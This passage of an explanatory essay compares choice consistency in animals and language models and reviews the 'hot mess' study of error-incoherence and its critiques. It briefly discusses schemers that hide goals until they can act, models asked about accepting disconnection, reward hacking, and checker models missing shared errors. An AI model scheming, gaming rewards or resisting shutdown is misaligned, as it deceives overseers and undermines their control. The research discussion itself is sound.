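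A fair test would fix the costs beforehand. Researchers could ask people how much they would pay to skip a minute of arithmetic, measure how accurate each method is for them, and write down the stake at which each person should switch to the careful one. For the shopper, that stake is £2. If she and most others switched at around the predicted stakes, that would strongly support the theory. If they ignored the stakes, or switched when they shouldn't according to the theory, the researchers would have to conclude that these contradictions were plain errors.

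On this account, more ability doesn't guarantee more consistency. A shopper who can work out the price per gram in 30 seconds uses 15p worth of her time, so the calculation is worthwhile for savings above £1 instead of £2. She should therefore contradict herself less often than the slower shopper. But her time may also be worth twice as much, because she has better things to do with it. Then the 30 seconds are worth 30p, and she should just glance at the coffee labels as often as the slower shopper does.

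## Whether other animals choose more consistently than humans

The scientists in Sohl-Dickstein's survey tended to rank clever creatures as less coherent, but these rankings were opinions. In 2013, Keith Stanovich argued that experiments support the same conclusion, because humans often violate the axioms of rational choice while other animals largely obey them. He thought the axioms were easier for a creature with a simpler mind to follow.

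### Why a simple mind might be more consistent

One of his reasons is that people respond to the context of a choice as well as to the options. Suppose a guest takes a slice of cake when two are left on the plate but declines when there is only one, because she doesn't want to take the last slice. No single ranking of "cake" and "nothing" fits both choices. A dog would eat the cake both times. The guest's choices are consistent if we treat "a slice" and "the last slice" as different options, but an experimenter who records only whether each of them took cake will rate the dog as more consistent.

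People also choose things for what they symbolise. A man might refuse £500 for his late father's watch and refuse to pay £50 for an identical one in a shop.

Stanovich's third reason is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking but wish he didn't. If he buys cigarettes on Monday and throws them away on Tuesday, he looks less consistent than a rat that presses the same lever every day. But the wish may also lead him to join a stop-smoking programme or stay out of smoky bars, which could make him more consistent by next year.

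Some evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers as unfair. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes a version that Jensen, Call and Tomasello devised for chimpanzees in 2007. The chimpanzees almost always made selfish offers and almost always accepted any offer above zero. Stanovich also cites an experiment by Knoch and colleagues in which people accepted more low offers while magnetic stimulation disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex, so turning down free money seems to require extra mental processing.

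However, a woman who rejects every offer below $3 out of $10 hasn't contradicted herself. She wants fairness as well as money, and a utility function can include both. In the game, chimpanzees come closer than humans to maximising the payoff that the experimenter chose, but that doesn't mean their preferences are more consistent.

Zilhão makes a similar complaint, using the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between "rational" as reasoning well from beliefs and desires, as choosing consistently, and as maximising biological fitness. Stanovich assumes that natural selection for fitness will produce consistent choices unless a complicated mind interferes. Zilhão denies this, and concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no better at rational choice than people are.

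### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. The player can then keep her door or switch to the remaining one. Switching loses only if her first pick was right, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the host has to leave the prize door shut, so switching wins. She should therefore always switch, but most people stay.

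Herbranson and Schroeder, in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (2010), replaced the doors of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys and the prize with grain. Their six pigeons switched on 36 per cent of trials on the first day and 96 per cent on the thirtieth. Six students played an equivalent game of 200 rounds on a touch screen, without the game-show story. They switched 57 per cent of the time in the first 50 rounds and 66 per cent in the last 50.

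*Pigeons, Humans, and the Monty Hall Dilemma* calls the human strategy probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. A player who switches two times in three wins about 56 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 67 per cent for one who always switches. People may do this because they are looking for a pattern that would let them win every time. That would fit Stanovich's view that a more elaborate mind can be a handicap.

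The pigeons had not worked out the puzzle, though. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the game so that staying was the better choice, another six pigeons learned to stay. The pigeons in the original game also had far more practice than the humans, with up to 100 trials a day for a month.

Later work undermines the contrast between the species. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. Some individuals of both species came close to always switching, but most did not. A review by Beran describes other primates failing the problem in humanlike ways.

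Many of the preschool children in Mazur and Kahlbaugh's study always switched or always stayed, right from the start. A child who always stays is perfectly consistent but wins only a third of the time, so consistent choices in this game aren't necessarily good ones.

### Sunk costs

In 1999, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton made another comparison that seemed to favour animals. They argued that no animal had clearly shown the sunk-cost effect, and that young children showed it less than adults. They suggested that adults learn the rule "don't waste" and apply it where it doesn't belong.

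Apparent cases of the sunk cost fallacy in animals are hard to interpret because past effort often predicts future benefit. If chicks take four weeks to raise, a bird that has fed them for three has only one week of work left, so it has good reason to defend them more fiercely than newly laid eggs. But better experiments may have undermined the idea that animals are less prone to the fallacy than humans. According to the reference entry *Sunk cost fallacy*, research by Sweis and colleagues in 2018 suggests that mice, rats and humans are all sensitive to sunk costs once they have decided to pursue a reward.

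### Cycles and decoys in simple creatures

A simple nervous system does not guarantee consistent choices, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms choosing between pairs of smells preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole, the same kind of cycle that cost the holidaymaker £3. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm had a consistent ranking and only the group's majority choices formed a cycle. However, they searched for the combination of doses that produced the cycle most reliably, so the result shows that worms can have cyclic preferences, but not that they often do.

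Insects and birds make similarly inconsistent choices when options differ in two ways. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment, reported by Sharoni Shafir in 1994, in which honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers. The flowers ranged from short ones with weak sugar solution to long ones with strong solution. A bee could form a cycle of preferences the way Tversky expected his students to, by comparing neighbouring flowers on length and the two extremes on sugar.

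In 2001, Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins inside tubes. The options were one raisin 28 centimetres in, two raisins at 42 centimetres, and three raisins at 56 centimetres. The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but did not prefer one to three.

An animal's choices can also be inconsistent without forming a cycle, if a third option changes its preference between the first two. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan found this in 2015 when they played simulated male calls to female túngara frogs. Adding a third, less attractive caller reversed the females' preference between the other two. Slime mould has no neurons, but Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported in 2011 that its preference between foods also changed when they added another food. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* compares this result to human choices.

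Yet slime mould consistently picks the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as food concentration, according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*. Choices seem to become inconsistent when a creature has to weigh one attribute against another.

### When inconsistency pays

Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes. Suppose starlings choose between a small meal now and a larger one after a wait. One group has only these options. A second group also has trials with a poor third option, so these birds eat less over the day. If hungry birds favour the quick meal, the two groups will choose differently, and the third option will appear to have confused the second group.

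Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorenzo Pompilio and Kacelnik showed in 2004 that this can happen with real starlings. Adding an inferior option affected the birds' choices when it also changed their energy state, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed that difference. This problem is worse in animal experiments than in human ones, because an experimenter can describe the options to a person but has to let a bird experience them, usually by eating.

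The options available later can also matter. Suppose a bird needs 3 units of food by nightfall and can feed twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. A safe patch always gives 1 unit. A risky patch gives 3 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If these are the only patches, the bird should start with the risky one, because two attempts give it a 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 chance of surviving. Starting with the safe patch gives it only a 0.4 chance.

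If a third patch opens in the afternoon and gives 2 units with probability 0.8, the bird should start with the safe patch, because finishing with the new one then gives it a 0.8 chance. The two morning patches are the same as before, but the best choice between them has reversed. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that maximising fitness can even produce intransitive choices.

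An animal may also follow a rule that works in the wild but fails in the laboratory. In some experiments, birds give up food for an option that tells them sooner whether food is coming, even though they can't use the information. *Irrational choice and the value of information* studied this in starlings and concluded that their minds are adapted to a world where animals can act on such information. For example, a wild starling can normally leave a patch once it knows the patch is empty.

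Zilhão warns that this kind of explanation becomes trivial if researchers take it too far, much as Shah could find a utility function for a robot that twitches. The 2004 starling experiment avoids this problem because the researchers varied the birds' energy state and checked whether the contradiction went away. Without a similar test, we don't know whether the jays and frogs had good reasons for their choices.

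### Ant colonies and single ants

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies that move to a new nest when theirs is damaged. In 2009, Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered colonies a choice between two nests, one better because it was darker and the other because it had a smaller entrance. Adding an inferior third nest did not change the colonies' preference. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Pratt found that adding one did change the preferences of single ants. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) adds that single ants choose worse when they have too many options, while colonies do not.

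The difference may arise because a colony can choose a nest without any ant comparing nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant that visits a nest either accepts it and recruits others or rejects it and keeps searching. If the ants' standards are spread evenly from 1 to 100, a nest of quality 60 satisfies 60 per cent of its visitors and one of quality 50 satisfies 50 per cent. A third nest of quality 20 may attract some visitors, but it doesn't change how the other ants judge the first two. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found this kind of variation among workers of another ant species, whose colonies preferred the better of two options.

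*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) tested whether single ants compare nests with each other while colonies evaluate them in parallel. The time they take to choose suggests that they do. Single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, as expected if they are comparing them, but colonies take less time.

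Colonies do worse than single ants when the difference between two nests is easy to see, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* says only that colonies are immune to irrational choices in some situations. A colony could also settle on a nest because some ants happened to reach it first and recruited others to it.

An ant colony can handle more options than a single ant and chooses more consistently, which is the reverse of the trend in Sohl-Dickstein's survey. But the colony's consistency seems to come from how its members share the work, so a cleverer ant would not necessarily be as consistent, and neither would a company or government organised differently.

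### No common scale

These experiments do not measure the consistency of different species on a common scale. The worms chose smells, the jays chose raisins and the frogs chose mates, and in each case the researchers picked options that might expose a contradiction. A species that fails one of these tests is therefore not necessarily less consistent than a species that has not been tested.

The budget test that Choi and colleagues gave to Dutch adults is the best candidate for measuring consistency across species. John Kagel and other economists gave rats a version in which the animals divided a limited number of lever presses between two drinks. But scores would be comparable only if every species had a similar chance to fail. A person who makes 25 choices has 300 pairs of choices that might conflict, while a rat that faces three budgets has only three. The options would also have to matter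 equally to each species and leave each subject's hunger or thirst unchanged.

Experiments that give different species closely matched tasks tend to find smaller differences between them. *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans* gave six pigeons and 27 people the same kinds of gamble, which both learned about from experience. The pigeons could choose between one cup of food and an even chance of none or two, or between three cups and an even chance of two or four. People earned points by choosing between doors on a screen. Both species took more risks when the rewards were larger. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, reviews other tests on pigeons and finds that the birds either have the ability being tested or show biases like ours.

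A law relating intelligence to coherence would also need a ranking of species by intelligence, which is no easier to find. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes pigeons that learned to classify images of tissue as benign or malignant about as accurately as experienced human pathologists. Success on this one task doesn't show that pigeons are generally as intelligent as pathologists, so it can't be used to rank the two species.

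The animal experiments therefore give little support to the claim that intelligence makes an agent less consistent, and none to the opposite claim, since clever and simple creatures both contradict themselves. They suggest that contradictions are more likely when options differ in several ways. A person choosing a job may have to weigh the salary, the commute, her children's school and her mother's opinion, while slime mould often only has to find the richer food. She may contradict herself more often over a lifetime because she faces more choices of this kind, even if she would do no worse than slime mould on any one of them.

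## How the errors of language models change with scale and task length

A researcher can ask a language model the same exam question thirty times, and the model will answer each time as if it had never seen the question before. Students and pigeons can't be tested this way because they learn from the first attempt. Hägele and colleagues used this property in the summer of 2025 to test the hot mess theory on AI systems, and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their main experiments test whether a model repeats its errors, rather than what its goals are.

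### How much of an error is erratic

To calculate error-incoherence for a whole test, the researchers add up squared bias and variance over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ (total squared bias + total variance).

The Brier score, one of the paper's measures of error, treats an answer as a list of numbers, one for each option. Suppose the options are A to D and the right answer is A, written (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that answers A 95 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent of the time has an average answer of (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0), so its squared bias is (1 − 0.95)² + (0 − 0.05)² = 0.005. Its error is 0 when it answers A and 1² + 1² = 2 when it answers B, which averages 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The variance is the remaining 0.095, so error-incoherence is 0.095 ÷ 0.1 = 0.95.

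This equals the model's accuracy, and not by coincidence. If a model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and its total error is 2(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = [2(1 − p) − 2(1 − p)²] ÷ [2(1 − p)] = p.

This algebra and the figures below apply the researchers' formula but do not come from their paper.

| Answers to one question with four options | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
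|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Right 50% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of the four at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Any of the three wrong ones at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An almost perfect model therefore scores much higher than one that guesses. Hägele and colleagues say that a score of 1 means errors are random, but on the Brier version a model that always commits to one option can get close to 1 only if it is nearly always right. Their main charts use a version based on KL divergence, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily and gives a random guesser a score closer to 1. They found similar trends with both.

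On tasks that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the probability that the model succeeds when we pick one of its failures at random and run the same task again.

Error-incoherence depends only on outcomes, so a low score doesn't mean that the model has a settled wrong goal. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a 500-step task. It finishes the task about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so its error-incoherence is below 0.01. Almost all of its error counts as consistent, even though the failures are unrelated accidents at different steps.

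### The models and the tests

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were all at or near the frontier at the time. They also tested Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes that anyone can download. All of these are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Two of the tests were multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (school and university subjects). The models answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten randomly chosen sets of worked examples. In the main version, the frontier models gave a probability for every option instead of picking one, so that their answers could express uncertainty without guessing.

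In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, each model worked as an agent that could run commands, and programs called unit tests checked its code. The researchers ran each model on the whole set 30 times. The last questions were about the models themselves, for example whether they would accept being disconnected. For these, the researchers measured bias as distance from the answer the question writers had labelled safe.

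Thirty attempts seem to be enough for stable averages over a whole test. When the researchers took 100 attempts from o3-mini on GPQA and recalculated the figures from smaller samples, the averages settled at around 30 attempts, though the figures for single questions did not necessarily settle by then.

### Errors scatter more when models reason for longer

In every test, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates errors on long tasks. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected.

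Making more mistakes doesn't by itself raise error-incoherence. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* overlooked this in calling the result trivially obvious, on the grounds that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are variance. If a model's accuracy on a question falls from 95 to 50 per cent and its wrong answer is always the same, its error-incoherence falls from 0.95 to 0.5. For the score to rise while accuracy falls, the kind of failure has to change. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. It scores 0. If it then gets each of 100 hard questions right 60 per cent of the time, with one recurring wrong answer to each, it scores 0.6. The models in the study seem to have changed in roughly this way, from errors they repeated to errors they made only some of the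 time.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the *same* question. They split the 30 attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the questions could explain why incoherence rises with longer reasoning. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could end at any of them. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model chooses it half the time after both short and long reasoning. If all its wrong answers after short reasoning are B, its incoherence score is 0.5. If they spread evenly over B, C and D after long reasoning, the score is 0.67, though accuracy hasn't changed. People's mistakes might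 scatter in the same way on questions with many tempting errors. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that long reasoning makes a model lose its purpose. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict errors on long tasks, because the errors would scatter either way.

By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer, by setting a larger reasoning budget, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible. A student given an extra hour can check her work, but one who takes an hour longer than usual on a question is probably stuck. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models to backtrack and correct errors, but when they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, they found no clear pattern.

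*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a more specific cause. Its author suspects that an agent often loses track of an important instruction among thousands of later words, even though it understood the instruction at first. The other two possible causes are that the agent never looked for information it needed, and that it had the information but its values led it to the wrong choice. To tell the three apart, the author would rerun failed cases with the instruction repeated just before the decision, and in other trials give the model an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted despite both changes would be failures of values.

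The author expects few to survive the test but hasn't run it. Some of these failures also may not be erratic. An agent that never checks whether a database is in use before deleting it will make the same mistake every time, which counts as bias.

### Larger models

The results for scale are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easier questions, where variance fell faster than bias, but rose on the hardest questions, where variance fell more slowly than bias.

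Results were similar for Qwen3 on GPQA and for another model family, Gemma 3, on most tests. Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU, where its errors on the hardest questions were not more erratic in larger models. On both exams, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

Ordinary improvement could produce both trends. Suppose a small model answers 90 questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of 10 others. Its error-incoherence is 0.51. A larger model gets the 90 questions right 99 per cent of the time but still fails the same 10, so its score falls to 0.08, because almost all of its remaining errors are repeated ones. The answer key could even be wrong on some of those 10, though the researchers assume it has no mistakes. Suppose instead that the questions are so hard that the small model always gives the same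 wrong answer to each of them, while the larger one gets each right half the time. The score then rises from 0 to 0.5. The larger model is better in both cases, and we can't tell from either change whether its goals are more or less unified.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM accuses the researchers of selective emphasis. They stress in their abstract that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he thinks error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the relevant experiments. Gemma 3's fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, and he thinks the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. He first claimed that larger models did better in almost every experiment, but changed this after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out exceptions. On one set of questions, for example, Claude Opus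 4's errors were more erratic than those of the smaller Sonnet 4.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings where the paper compares the two. But one is his 2023 survey of scientists' opinions, and the other is an experiment on tiny networks that don't use language. Only the third setting uses real language models, and its result is mixed. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't *consistently* make errors less erratic on a fixed task, fits the data well, but the claim that "larger models are hotter messes" does not.

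### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The experiment on tiny networks is closer to the hot mess theory. It tests whether a system learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal reliably.

The researchers wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking small downhill steps of fixed length. The bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 runs of the program and trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict its next step from its current position, with the numbers written out digit by digit. Each network then had to complete its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, so any error in one step affected all the later ones.

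The larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Variance has a slightly different meaning here than in the exams, because it comes from the different starting points. The researchers always took the digit to which a network gave the highest probability, so repeating a run from the same point would have given the same result.

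RobertM thinks the experiment provides almost no evidence about dangerous AI, because the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. A network that lacks ability may err in the same direction every time without aiming for that result.

Johnston defends the experiment by arguing that Yudkowsky's theory of misalignment assumes an AI's competence will extend to new situations better than its good goals will. Such a system should fail consistently, since it can pursue its goal competently and usually has no reason to act at random. He cites an agent that was trained to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. If the errors of more capable systems turn out to be mostly variance, that is evidence that these systems learn the right goals before they become fully competent.

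I think Johnston is right about the direction of the evidence, which he describes as extremely weak. But the networks had only one goal to learn, because every recorded journey led towards the lowest point and the data contained no rival goal like running to the right in the coin game. A more informative experiment would train networks on journeys where the lowest point always coincided with a landmark, then test them with the two apart. If the larger networks consistently went to the landmark, bias would have increased with scale.

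### Why errors might build up

Hägele and colleagues suggest an explanation for why longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors, though they did not test it. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines what happens next. Each word it writes becomes part of its input and so affects the next word. Nothing in this process forces the model towards a goal, so training has to do that.

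The paper says that goal-pursuing systems have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that they are as vanishingly rare as the number 0.5 is among the numbers between 0 and 1. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the reply about grammatical English and says it is his point, since every interesting property takes work to train. If so, the rarity of goal-pursuing systems is no reason to think that consistent goals are harder to train than grammar, which models have mastered.

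The researchers also suggest that variance accumulates when nothing corrects it. A related problem on long tasks is that a confused agent tends to stay confused, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring the reliability of AI agents.

Suppose a robot is meant to walk in a straight line, but at each step it strays one centimetre to the left or right at random. After 100 steps the variance of its position is 100, so it is typically about 10 centimetres off the line. If it halved its deviation before each new step, the variance would never exceed 1.34.

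But steady errors accumulate as well, and they do so faster. Let the uncorrected robot also lean a tenth of a centimetre to the left at every step:

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The steady bias is hard to detect over 10 steps but accounts for almost all of the error after 1,000. The accumulation of errors therefore doesn't by itself explain why they become *more* erratic on longer tasks. The models in the study may have had little steady bias on these tasks, or may have corrected it better than they corrected their random errors. A slightly wrong goal could have a similar effect to the steady bias, so the trend on tasks of a few hundred steps might not continue on much longer ones.

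### Averaging several attempts

If errors differ from one attempt to the next, averaging several attempts should cancel some of them. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same. For the model that is right 95 per cent of the time, averaging 10 answers would cut the variance from 0.095 to 0.0095 and leave the squared bias at 0.005, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.95 to 0.66. With 32 answers, it would fall to 0.37.

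Combining several attempts works for exam answers because nobody acts on the individual answers first. If an agent empties a bank account on one attempt, averaging that attempt with nine others in which it didn't won't restore the money. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect to averaging, and some of these don't require actions to be undone. For example, an agent can test its code before installing it.

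### What the experiments say about dangerous AI

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Much of the criticism on LessWrong was about the original paper's use of the word "incoherence" instead of "error incoherence". One commenter compared the paper to a mistake described in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which a researcher names a new technical quantity after a familiar human trait, studies the quantity, and then announces discoveries about the trait. A reader of the headline would think the experiments measured whether a model works against itself, when they measured whether its errors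 repeat.

Another objection was that random behaviour is sometimes the best policy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors picks each move at random, with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If a researcher scored the moves against a single "correct" one, the player would look erratic. This doesn't affect the exam results, because answering a chemistry question at random gains nothing. It would be a serious problem for anyone who extended the measure to negotiation, computer security or creative writing.

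In the objection most relevant to safety, RobertM argues that the paper assumes away schemers, AIs that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that its makers don't want, and that counts as bias. Both points seem right to me. Sabotage would count as bias once it happened, but no exam in this study gave a schemer a reason to begin. If it answered honestly and made occasional slips, it would score 0.95 like any other good student. The results are therefore some evidence about the mistakes models make while trying to do a task, but very little evidence about what they would do if they stopped trying.

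The researchers describe a further limit. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its makers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, where the training objective matched the intended answer. Suppose a company trains a help-desk AI on customer ratings, but customers give high ratings to confident wrong answers. As the AI improves, its variance and the first gap would shrink towards zero but the second gap would remain, so its errors would become almost entirely consistent. The researchers worry about cases like this and want more research on badly chosen training goals and reward hacking, which the next section covers.

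*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a model whose answers gradually drift away from the facts after successive updates, while remaining consistent with one another and passing the usual checks. Kinne argues that measures of bias and variance can't reveal this drift. With an up-to-date answer key they could, because the drift would appear as growing bias. But a hospital that uses AI to interpret new scans often has no such key, and checking the model's answers against one another would miss the drift.

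### What the researchers changed

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The researchers replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper's abstract and clarified in the post that they measure the share of error due to variance, which is separate from how often a model fails. In the post, they also changed their description of the results from "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence", and narrowed a heading from the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" to the claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They added a paragraph on the limits of the method.

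The prediction about industrial accidents remained after the revision. Sohl-Dickstein defends it by arguing that trends measured in small systems have often continued in large ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. This preference is reasonable where there is a steady trend to extend. The relation between incoherence and task length may be steady enough, but the relation with model size changes direction depending on how hard the questions are.

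He also rejects the argument that AI companies will remove the problem through training because they want systems that can finish long projects. He says companies try to reduce the total number of errors and put no meaningful pressure on how those errors divide into bias and variance. That seems true of their intentions, but an easy way to remove erratic errors, such as a program that checks each step, would lower error-incoherence whether or not anyone measured it.

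### Evidence from other models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models released in 2026, though several newer studies measure related things.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models for their views on topics such as introspection and AI safety. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of examples, often to study misalignment, typically contradicted themselves a lot. This suggests that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to contradictory opinions. The result doesn't conflict with Hägele and colleagues' findings, because a model can hold steady opinions and still make scattered mistakes in long calculations.

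*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only modest consistency when agents repeated the same tasks, and even recent frontier models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied greatly. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

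*ReFlect* (2026) measured how often two older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, repeated the same wrong answer. Among the problems they got wrong with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, about 21 per cent had the same wrong answer on all three attempts. This figure fell to about 10 per cent when a model reviewed its failures and tried again. It rose to between 25 and 31 per cent when a model passed the calculations to a program, because the same code gives the same wrong result every time. Error-incoherence therefore depends partly on the software around a model, which developers can change without altering the model.

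Some errors are very consistent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to people and to 46 open-weight models, and found that even odd-looking mistakes on single problems recurred across the models. Hägele and colleagues did not measure this agreement between models, but it matters for safety because if a company uses a second model to check the first one's work, the checker will miss the mistakes they share.

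### Rarer failures, more of them erratic

A commenter on LessWrong asked how anyone could think that AI agents are becoming less coherent when the industry is so eager to improve on METR's test of long tasks. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizons of new models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or increased nearly sevenfold each year. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tests can't reliably measure longer ones.

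Models that complete two days' worth of human work must keep track of what they are doing, or notice when they lose track, far better than the models of 2023 did. The growth in time horizons is therefore strong evidence against the idea that more capable models are hopeless at sustained projects. It doesn't contradict the result about errors, because models with the same horizon can differ in error-incoherence. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the 16-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on each task, its error-incoherence is 0.5, but if it always completes the same half and always fails the rest, its error-incoherence is 0.

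Suppose an older model fails 40 of 100 jobs, 30 through mistakes it would repeat on another attempt and 10 through erratic ones. A newer model fails 5 of 100, 1 through a repeatable mistake and 4 through erratic ones. The erratic share of failures has risen from 25 to 80 per cent, although both kinds have become rarer. If people respond by giving the newer model 1,000 jobs instead of 100, they will see about 40 erratic failures instead of 10, and about 10 repeatable ones instead of 30. The repeatable failures may still deserve more attention, because thousands of copies of the model could all make the same mistake on the same day.

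## Whether more capable AI systems have firmer preferences and seek reward more

To find out whether AI systems develop firmer preferences as they become more capable, researchers have given models thousands of choices and checked whether a single ranking fits those choices. A model's error-incoherence doesn't show how firm its preferences are, just as a typist's mistakes don't show how firm her political views are. Whether models seek reward is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from models that cheat on tests.

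### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options and combined the results.

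They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The model should then choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the gap is one standard deviation and the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

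The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Cycles were also rarer in these models. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

A model can produce fewer cycles without having acquired new values. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes and follows that ranking in each comparison with probability p. The chance of a cycle is then p(1 − p), which is 9 per cent when p is 0.9 and just under 1 per cent when p is 0.99. A small model could have much the same ranking as a large one but follow it less reliably, as the less able Danes seem to have done with their taste for risk. The larger model has greater preference consistency whether it has new values or follows much the same ranking more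 reliably.

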